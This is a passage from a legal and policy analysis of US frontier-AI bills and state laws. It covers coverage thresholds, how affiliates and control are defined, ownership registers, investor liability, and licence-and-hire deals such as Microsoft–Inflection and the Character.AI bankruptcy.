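The revenue condition does little to protect small companies, because few of them will spend $1 billion on AI. It removes from the large tier only developers that have spent at least $1 billion and earned no more than $50 million in three years, such as a well-funded lab that does not release its models. Such a lab's risks come mostly from internal use, but the bill would exempt it from the regular summaries of those risks. Anthropic's June proposal could cover the lab, because a developer can qualify through either high revenue or high spending.

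A lab without customers may still earn interest. At 4% interest, $1 billion in the bank earns $120 million over 36 months. The bill does not define "gross revenues", so a regulator could argue that the interest counts and puts the lab over $50 million. The lab would answer that companies usually report interest separately from revenue, and its reading seems more natural.

The government would have some power over a lab without revenue in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The licensed bodies that assess very large developers must refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but they would not assess a lab without revenue. To learn of the danger there, the Secretary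 would depend mainly on what the lab or a member of the public chose to report.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The Under Secretary could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary would have to set the thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware.

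For compute, that instruction conflicts with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. As algorithms improve, dangerous models can be trained with less compute, so a threshold meant to cover all of them has to fall. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least once every two years, but could only leave the compute threshold where it is or raise it, and raising it would exclude more dangerous models.

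An upward-only power makes more sense for the money thresholds. Inflation brings smaller companies above a fixed dollar amount, and a growing industry might push many firms over $1 billion. Raising the figures would keep the upper tiers for the leading companies. The upward-only limit also protects developers from an official who wants to extend the law without Congress. But Congress would have to pass another act each time more efficient methods made the compute threshold too high.

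### From the June draft to the SAFE AI Act

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes that the FRONTIER Act grew out of one part of a much broader discussion draft. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had no spending test. It classed developers as large if their revenue exceeded $500 million, as California does, and it covered only developers with at least $50 million in revenue, which excluded labs with no income. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, brought those labs under the basic duties by removing the revenue condition from the lowest tier.

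The draft's preemption of state law was more contentious. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Representative Lori Trahan, the draft's other sponsor, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

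The FRONTIER Act would displace less state law. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This would still affect all three state laws, so the bill's definitions could determine which companies have these duties anywhere in the country.

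Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The announcement refers to "frontier labs" but gives no threshold for coverage, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. A poorly chosen federal definition would do less damage under this bill because states could adopt stronger protections, so California could still cover a company that Congress had left out.

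Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter of the FRONTIER Act, was still pressing for a committee to consider amendments and vote on the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

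### Lab L and three other companies

Revenue and spending identify different kinds of company. The table compares L with three others, none of which has affiliates. The research lab has no revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose AI. The software company earns $20 billion a year but spends only $200 million of it on AI. Both have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The efficient lab earns and spends $2 billion a year, but its largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations.

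| Company | California, SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Frontier developer, not large | Outside | Frontier developer, not large | Large |
| Research lab | Frontier developer, not large | Covered | Outside | Frontier developer, not large |
| Software company | Large | Outside | Large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Efficient lab | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside |

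California's revenue test puts the law's heavier duties on the software company, for which AI is a sideline, and not on L or the research lab, which do little besides AI. This is defensible if the aim is to choose companies that can afford the paperwork, but spending is a better guide to who is building the most advanced models. If the FRONTIER Act displaced California's law, the software company would no longer have to publish a safety framework, and L would have to start publishing one.

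L's own revenue and spending would qualify it as large under the FRONTIER Act. It earned $200 million last year, against the $50 million required over three years, and spent $1.5 billion, against a minimum of $1 billion. It would have to pay for a yearly audit, name I among its owners when it registered, and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of using M in-house, which no state would require of L on its own.

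L's own revenue and spending are far too low for the very large tier. If company I counted as L's affiliate, its revenue would take their combined total past $5 billion, and they would reach the spending threshold if company I had spent at least $8.5 billion of its own money on AI development over the same 36 months. L would then need a licensed outside body to assess its safety work, even though neither M nor the way L trained it had changed.

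## When does an investor or parent company count as part of the developer?

American frontier-model laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's, so Lab L's duties can depend on its relationship with investor I. Affiliates are companies linked by control, but none of the three state laws defines control, and neither does the FRONTIER Act's list of definitions. Investor I has a 30% stake, and other areas of law treat stakes of that size in different ways.

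### A group's money, one company's duties

An affiliate clause adds up money across a group of companies, but it doesn't make the other companies answerable for what the developer does. Suppose company I is an affiliate of developer L and had revenue of $10 billion last year. Under California's law, L's revenue then counts as $10.2 billion instead of $200 million, so L becomes a large frontier developer. L must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine L for ignoring it, but company I has no new duties.

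The other two states' laws work the same way. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its general penalties to large frontier developers, not to their affiliates. The act lets a developer argue that another person was responsible for a harm, so L could blame I for an accident, but this would not give I any duties under the act.

The clause counts all of an affiliate's revenue, however small the stake that gives control. Investor I's full $10 billion would count toward L's total, not just 30% of it. So would the full revenue of any other company that investor I controls, even one in an unrelated business such as furniture. If investor I falls just short of controlling L, it adds nothing to the total.

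The state laws also don't fully specify how to combine revenues. Suppose a smaller investor controls L and earns $350 million a year, of which $150 million comes from selling computing time to L. Adding L's $200 million gives $550 million, which is over the $500 million threshold. Group accounts normally leave out sales between members, which would reduce the total to $400 million. The laws refer to the "gross revenues" of the developer and its affiliates "collectively", but don't specify whether to exclude these sales. They also don't specify whether an investor that gains control of L in March adds its revenue from the previous calendar year, when it was not yet an affiliate.

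These laws use the word "affiliate" only to set the revenue threshold. Both the FRONTIER Act and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but neither text extends this ban to affiliates. An auditing firm that I owned could therefore argue that it was free to audit L as long as the firm itself held no shares in L. Both texts also require the audit to be "independent", and a court might still find that this one was not.

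### One missing phrase in the FRONTIER Act

The state laws share one definition of an affiliate. In the text from Counsel Stack, it is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The wording closely follows a definition that US securities regulators have used for decades. The state definition covers a parent that owns L outright or through a chain of holding companies.

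The FRONTIER Act leaves out "directly or indirectly". The U.S. House version defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or has one of the other two relationships with it through an intermediary. Read literally, this excludes a parent that holds all of L's shares itself, though the parent would become an affiliate if it moved the shares into a holding company.

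A court would probably avoid this result, because it would let a group escape the upper tiers by having fewer layers of ownership. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes those tiers as "measured with affiliates" and gives no sign that the sponsors meant to exclude direct parents. But a company facing an expensive audit would have a reasonable argument from the text. The House referred the bill to two committees when it was introduced, and either could fix the problem by restoring the missing words.

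### How much control is control?

Even with better wording, someone must decide whether I controls L. A court would probably start with definitions in related laws, and California has at least two. Its Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. Its consumer privacy law says a company controls another if it has more than half the votes of any class of shares, controls the election of most directors, or has the power to exercise a "controlling influence" over management.

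L could argue under either definition that a 30% holder can be outvoted. The state would want to know who holds the other 70%. I probably lacks control if L's founders hold 55% and vote together, but probably has it if hundreds of employees and small funds hold the other 70% and I chooses three of five directors.

I's power over L's computing supply is harder to classify. I might be able to stop a training run or get a better price by threatening to switch off the machines. But being able to stop L's work is different from being able to direct it, and courts do not usually treat a supplier as controlling a customer just because the customer depends on it. The argument for control would be stronger if the supply contract let I approve L's research plans or choice of chief executive.

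US bank law is more exact. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has 25% or more of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most directors. The Federal Reserve can also find a controlling influence below 25%, and since 2020 it has published presumptions for this purpose. They combine votes with business dealings:

| Share of votes in the second company | Control is presumed if business between the two makes up at least |
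|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% of the second company's revenue or expenses |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% |

This approach suits AI partnerships because it counts shares and dependence together. If I's shares carry votes, its 30% stake would count as control without further inquiry. If I reduced its stake to 20%, the Federal Reserve would still presume control, because computing time surely accounts for more than 2% of L's expenses.

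Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, has moved the other way. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay award, although the state's supreme court later restored the award. In 2025 the legislature changed the rules for deals in which a company's owners have a conflict of interest. A minority shareholder now counts as controlling the company only if it has at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. Under that test I does not control L, no matter how much L depends on I's chips.

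British merger law has a lower standard called "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) generally presumes that an investor with more than 25% of the votes has this influence, because that investor can block some important resolutions. It may examine any holding of 15% or more, and occasionally a smaller one. The standard is low because meeting it only allows the CMA to review a deal. If a law used the same standard to decide whose revenue counts toward a developer's total, it would treat many ordinary minority investors as part of the developer.

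### Ownership tests in export control

US export rules sometimes depend on share ownership rather than control. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. In September 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security extended these restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies' combined stakes, held directly or indirectly, are at least 50%. A foreign lab owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, but if the stakes were 30% and 19%, it would not be covered automatically, even if the two companies ran it together.

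The government suspended this rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce.

Another export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on where a group has its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in China and several other countries, as well as those whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered there. A Canadian lab with a Chinese parent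 would be covered, but one with a 30% Chinese investor probably would not, since few people would call such an investor a parent.

A fixed percentage is easy to check, and a company can tell in advance whether it will meet the threshold. But an investor can easily avoid the threshold by stopping at 49%, or by taking non-voting shares and getting its influence from a contract.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

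The largest AI partnerships rely heavily on contracts of that kind. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three of these partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had used its legal powers to obtain documents from all five companies.

The report found that the cloud companies had received significant rights to equity and a share of revenue. They also had some rights to be consulted, some control, and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The partners shared chips, staff and confidential information, which could let an investor learn a lab's technical methods. The staff warned that the deals might make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. The staff did not decide whether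 any investor controlled a lab or whether the deals broke the law.

Microsoft's position is closest to investor I's. Under terms announced in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, Microsoft held about 27% of that business and kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Despite these ties, Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that held about 26% of the business, has that power.

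The CMA had already examined the same relationship for more than a year. In March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained "de facto control", meaning that it did not in practice determine OpenAI's policy. The CMA took into account OpenAI's decreasing reliance on Microsoft for computing power. British merger law applies when a company moves from one level of influence to a higher one, so the decision does not mean that Microsoft had little influence.

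Google's stake in Anthropic is smaller, at 14% according to court documents that became public in March 2025, and carries no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings. The CMA concluded in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Two months earlier, it had cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic without having to decide how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British turnover was below the £70 million then required and the companies' combined share of supply was too low.

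Under tests based on who elects the board, the most likely affiliates are the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up with the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Both bodies sell almost nothing, and the investors with hundreds of billions in revenue may not count as affiliates.

This makes no practical difference to which California tier OpenAI and Anthropic fall into, because each earns far more than $500 million a year. An affiliate clause matters mostly for labs like L, which are too small to qualify alone but have rich backers.

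### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 by exchanging shares. If xAI remained a separate subsidiary, it was clearly SpaceX's affiliate under the state definitions, and SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches counted in determining xAI's tier.

Yet the purchase may have changed little, because Musk already controlled both companies. Under the New York and Illinois laws, two companies controlled by the same person are affiliates, and that person can be an individual. SpaceX's revenue would therefore have counted before the purchase, as would the revenue of the social network X, which had merged with xAI in 2025. Whether Tesla's revenue counts depends on whether Musk's minority stake gives him control of Tesla, the question that divided judges and legislators in Delaware.

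The FRONTIER Act gives odder results. Read literally, it would not have counted SpaceX as an affiliate of xAI before the purchase if Musk held his stakes in both companies directly, because there was no intermediary. For the same reason, it would not count SpaceX as an affiliate after the purchase if SpaceX held the xAI shares itself.

If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, so that xAI ceased to exist as a company, SpaceX would take over xAI's legal obligations. It would then be the frontier developer, rather than only a company whose revenue is added to xAI's. A group can therefore choose whether its richest company has the developer's duties by keeping the lab in a subsidiary or merging it into that company.

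The table compares the four relationships, assuming that I's shares carry votes, Google's stake and rights are as reported in 2025, and xAI is a wholly owned subsidiary.

| Test | Microsoft and OpenAI | Google and Anthropic | SpaceX and xAI | I and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% ownership | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Bank law: 25% of a class of voting shares | Depends on the votes attached to Microsoft's shares | Not met | Met | Met |
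| Delaware: a third of the votes, plus managerial power | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| UK: material influence | Met, according to the CMA | Not met, according to the CMA | Met | Presumed |

A control test does not decide who trained the model in any of these partnerships. Under the state laws, the developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and L, and an investor counts as one only if it ran or initiated the training. Under the EU's AI Act, if Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model that still carries OpenAI's name, OpenAI is the provider, even though customers pay Microsoft and the model runs on Microsoft's machines.

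### Can L split itself up?

Suppose L tries to stay below a threshold by setting up a subsidiary, T, to train its next frontier model. T spends $600 million over three years, while L keeps the other $900 million of spending and all the sales. T alone would fall below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold.

This plan fails under an ordinary affiliate clause. L controls T, so their spending and revenue count together, and T is large. But under the literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, L is not T's affiliate, because it controls T directly. L is still a frontier developer because it trained M, but T could claim to have only the basic duties for the new model.

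Splitting the training is a more serious problem, because affiliate clauses add up money but not operations. If one subsidiary pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company finishes it with another 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But the California and New York definitions count only the computing power that a person has used or intends to use, so each subsidiary could say that its own share was below the threshold.

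The state could reply that L, which planned both stages, initiated the training and intended to use the full amount. In New York and Illinois, it could also treat companies that act in concert as one "person". California's definitions don't support this second argument, so the state would have to rely more on the first there. Legislators could remove the doubt by counting operations across affiliates, as they already do with revenue.

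Employment law has dealt with similar tactics. The main federal law against workplace discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 workers, so an owner might split a business into companies with eight and nine workers to avoid it. Many American courts use an "integrated enterprise" test to decide whether to count all 17 together. They consider whether the companies share operations, managers and owners, and whether one office controls hiring and other staff matters. No single factor is decisive. Applied to L, this test would probably combine subsidiaries that shared researchers, chips and a training schedule, even if different people owned some of the shares.

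Combining companies to see whether a law applies is easier than making one company pay another's fines. If L put M in a subsidiary with no assets, a regulator might win its case and collect nothing. The regulator could then ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. American courts rarely do this just because one company owns another. They usually want evidence of abuse, such as mixed bank accounts or a subsidiary set up without enough money for its foreseeable debts, and proof that respecting the separation would be unjust.

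A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary. But it is directly liable if it operates the polluting facility, which means managing or directing the work related to pollution. By analogy, if engineers from I chose M's training data and supervised the run, the state could argue that I had trained M. The state would not have to prove that I controlled L or that either company had abused its corporate form.

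EU competition law is harsher on parents. When a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the European Commission can presume that the parent had decisive influence over it and hold both liable for the fine. The parent can try to rebut the presumption but seldom succeeds. A similar rule in a frontier-model law would make it pointless to hide M in an empty subsidiary and would not affect minority investors such as I.

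### Registers of owners

A regulator needs to know who owns a lab to apply any of these tests. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file ownership statements. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 left this requirement out, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, includes it.

| | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
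| Filed with | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Owners listed if the company is private | 5% or more | 5% or more | 5% or more |
| Owners listed if the company is public | 50% or more | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Former owners of 5% in the past five years | If private | If private | If private |
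| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
| Penalty for failing to file | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

Developers must also renew a statement early if ownership of a frontier model is transferred or the information in the statement changes materially. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but does not expressly require it to disclose their owners. Regulators therefore learn more from the statements than the public does.

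The state registers have a circular flaw. Only a large frontier developer has to file, and L counts as large only if I, or another rich company, is its affiliate. If L decides that I does not control it, L files nothing, and the regulator never receives the filing that would have revealed I's stake. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this in L's case because L's own revenue and spending make it large under that Act. The states could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to list its owners, which would be a very small burden for a small lab.

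The higher threshold for public companies creates another gap. If L sold shares on a stock exchange, its statement would no longer include I's 30% stake, which is below the 50% threshold. This gap matters less because US securities law already requires most investors with more than 5% of a public company's voting shares to disclose them.

The registers also record ownership but not contracts. They would show that I owns 30% of L, but not that I supplies all of L's chips or can veto L's budget. An investor that lent money in exchange for a right to receive shares later might not appear until it used that right. Amazon made much of its early investment in Anthropic through notes of this kind. Since the partnerships the Federal Trade Commission studied depended heavily on consultation rights, exclusivity and cloud spending, a register meant to reveal control should record those too.

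### Would binding investors deter funding?

Legislators could go beyond adding up money and hold investors responsible for a lab's conduct. The usual objection is that investors would then stop funding labs, or would demand so much in return that only the richest companies could afford to build frontier models. Limited liability exists partly because people invest more readily when they can lose no more than they put in.

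The objection is weak against affiliate clauses. If becoming large cost L $10 million a year, as assumed earlier, investor I would bear about $3 million of that through its 30% stake. The $10 million would add 2% to the $500 million L spends each year on AI development, so the investor is unlikely to withdraw over it.

Liability is different because, at the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, more than L earns. If investor I had to pay whatever L couldn't, it would have to price that risk before investing. The risk would be much greater if investor I also had to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

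American environmental law offers some evidence that this can deter funding. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's site if it could influence how the borrower handled waste. Bankers told Congress that they were turning away borrowers because of such risks. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that do not take part in managing the site, even if they could influence it. The episode supports the objection only against rules that make investors liable for influence they have but do not use.

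The 1996 rule has its own drawback, because it gives investors a reason to stay passive. If investor I became answerable for company L by taking part in safety decisions, the investor's lawyers would advise it to give up any right to question a risky training run. That would be a bad outcome, because the investor might be the only outsider able to stop such a run.

US securities law has a way to reduce this problem. Someone who controls a company that breaks the rules is liable along with it, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. A frontier-model law could similarly excuse an investor that used its influence to make the lab comply. Banking law places a different duty on parent companies, requiring a bank's holding company to be a source of financial strength when the bank is in trouble.

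Both rules apply to those in control, so neither would burden ordinary minority investors, who supply much of a young lab's money. The most defensible rule for I would depend on its conduct. If I only holds shares and rents out chips, a law can count its revenue without making it responsible for M. If I chooses the data, sets the schedule or orders L to skip a test, it is helping to develop M, and it would make little sense to exempt it because it is formally only a shareholder.

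## Who is the developer after the team has left?

A company can use a licence-and-hire deal to acquire most of what makes a lab valuable without buying any shares in it. An affiliate clause doesn't cover the hiring company because it doesn't control the lab, nor does a definition based on training, because it didn't train the lab's models.

### How the deal works

Suppose a large software company, H, wants Lab L's researchers but not its products. H hires 60 of L's 80 researchers, including the founders, and pays L $650 million for a non-exclusive licence to M, its weights and training code. L and its shareholders promise not to sue H over the hiring. L then pays the money to its shareholders, so investor I receives $195 million for its 30% stake. L keeps M, its customers, the other 20 researchers and its legal duties.

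The researchers can hardly avoid using what they learned at L, and the licence protects H from lawsuits when they do. The payout gives L's investors a return without a sale, so they are less likely to object. H also avoids L's debts and pending lawsuits, which it would have taken on in a merger.

Merger law explains why the licence is non-exclusive. Companies must notify the US authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but non-exclusive licences and employment contracts generally don't. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI startups look for a bailout from big tech* (2024) reports that many people in the industry regard such deals as acquisitions in all but name.

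### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, who turned out to be almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.

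The CMA, the UK's competition authority, investigated, and its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes five arrangements. Microsoft made the job offers and bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the recruitment. It enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period. The CMA removed the sums from the published text, but press reports put the total at about $650 million, nearly all of it for the licence.

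UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so it need not be a company. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment available on the open market, is not enough. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had bought only bare assets or a combination that let part of Inflection's business continue inside Microsoft.

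Microsoft argued that it had bought only inputs. It said that employees had resigned individually, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that the licence only prevented lawsuits. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone, while its former employees now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

The CMA disagreed. AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps developing it, so the CMA considered the development team the core of any AI business and doubted that the intellectual property would stay valuable without one. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of people one by one. The CMA concluded from both companies' internal documents that the team was continuing Inflection's consumer work at Microsoft. The employees' individual resignations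 made little difference to the CMA's view, because Microsoft made its offers only after securing the waiver. The CMA added that the team and its know-how would have amounted to an enterprise even without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered this kind of hiring deal before.

In September 2024 the CMA nevertheless cleared the deal. Pi had no more than 5% of British visits to chatbot websites, and competitors did not see it as a serious rival.

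The decision is good evidence that the ability to develop models can move with a team, but weaker support for holding the hiring company responsible for the old models. To review the deal, the CMA needed to find only that part of Inflection's business had moved. Inflection kept its latest model, planned to sell access to it, and announced in August 2024 that it would limit free use of Pi, so a regulator worried about Pi would still have had to deal with Inflection.

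### Later deals

The prices below come mostly from press reports and cover different things. For instance, Meta paid for a non-voting 49% stake, while Disney's payment includes pay for the people it is recruiting.

| Deal | Announced | Price | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost the whole team | Pi, the models and a plan to serve businesses |
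| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | Most staff and the chatbot |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive and some colleagues | Most staff and the data business |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some engineers | Most staff and the coding product |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | The cloud service |
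| Disney and Character.AI | October 2026 | $20 million for a licence and legal claims; about $180 million for staff | The former chief executive and 66 others | The chatbot and its models |

SpaceX's $60 billion option on Cursor is larger than any of these, but it covers the whole company.

The remaining companies have had very different outcomes. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought what was left of Windsurf within days. Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Groq, which designs chips, were never frontier labs, so a law on frontier developers would hardly have addressed who succeeded them.

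Competition authorities elsewhere in Europe largely agreed with the CMA about Inflection but could not act. The European Commission considered the deal a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that states could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. Germany's competition authority also found that hiring the team and licensing the technology amounted to a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review the deal.

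In the United States, the press reported a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the Inflection deal in 2024 and a Justice Department inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the commission would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. All these inquiries concern competition, so even if an authority had blocked a deal, it would not have decided who owed safety duties for the models.

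### What was left of Character.AI

In 2021, former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters played by a chatbot. Both founders returned to Google in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*, Google got a non-exclusive licence to the company's current language models, and most of the staff stayed at Character.AI. The company's general counsel became interim chief executive. Days later, about 100 employees questioned him about the company's future at a staff retreat, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

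Parents then sued, alleging that the chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the $2.7 billion deal prompted the parents to sue Google too. One complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025), accuses the product's programmers of having "walked away a billion dollars richer". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one mother's claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. That theory concerns what Google did before it hired any of the product's makers. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that both companies agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, so those cases will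 not establish whether hiring a product's makers can make a company responsible for it.

More claims followed, including a suit that the law firm Gibbs Mura filed in August 2026. On 12 October Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

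By then a second team was leaving. Disney had hired the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who started there ten days before the filing. *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney planned to spend about $180 million over three years on 66 recruits from a workforce of about 86. Disney also offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence and some of the company's legal claims. Creditors and injured users could claim a share of only the $20 million, because the $180 million would go to the staff rather than to Character.AI.

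The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy everything else (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer would take the brand, the apps and the AI models for over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer is less than a month old. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal the buyer's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

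If the court approves the two bids, the old company will be able to take responsibility for very little. The bids total about $52 million, not all in cash, while the company has debts of more than $50 million and faces lawsuits of unknown cost. It will have no product to repair and few people who know how the product worked. States can generally still enforce their safety and consumer laws against a bankrupt company, but bankruptcy restricts the collection of fines.

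The buyer will have to obey the law from the day it takes over. But the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of older claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and an order approving such a sale usually protects the buyer from claims over what the seller did.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, dozens of state attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the draft contract offered the assets "as-is" and left out all nine conditions the states had set. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. The announced terms now exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The states' pressure may well have helped,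 and they could apply it because a bankruptcy sale, unlike Google's 2024 deal with a solvent company, needs a judge's approval.

Character.AI almost certainly never trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. If it had, the bankrupt company would still be the frontier developer under California's definition, because it "has trained" the model. The buyer, Google and Disney would not become developers through these deals. New York's original RAISE Act would probably have made the buyer responsible, under a transfer rule that the legislature later dropped.

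### Three ways to follow the team

Legislators who want duties to follow the people could place some of those duties on named individuals. British financial regulation has done this since 2016. A bank must identify its senior managers, get the regulator's approval for each, and file a statement of what each is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator can still fine managers after they leave the bank. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts five years earlier.

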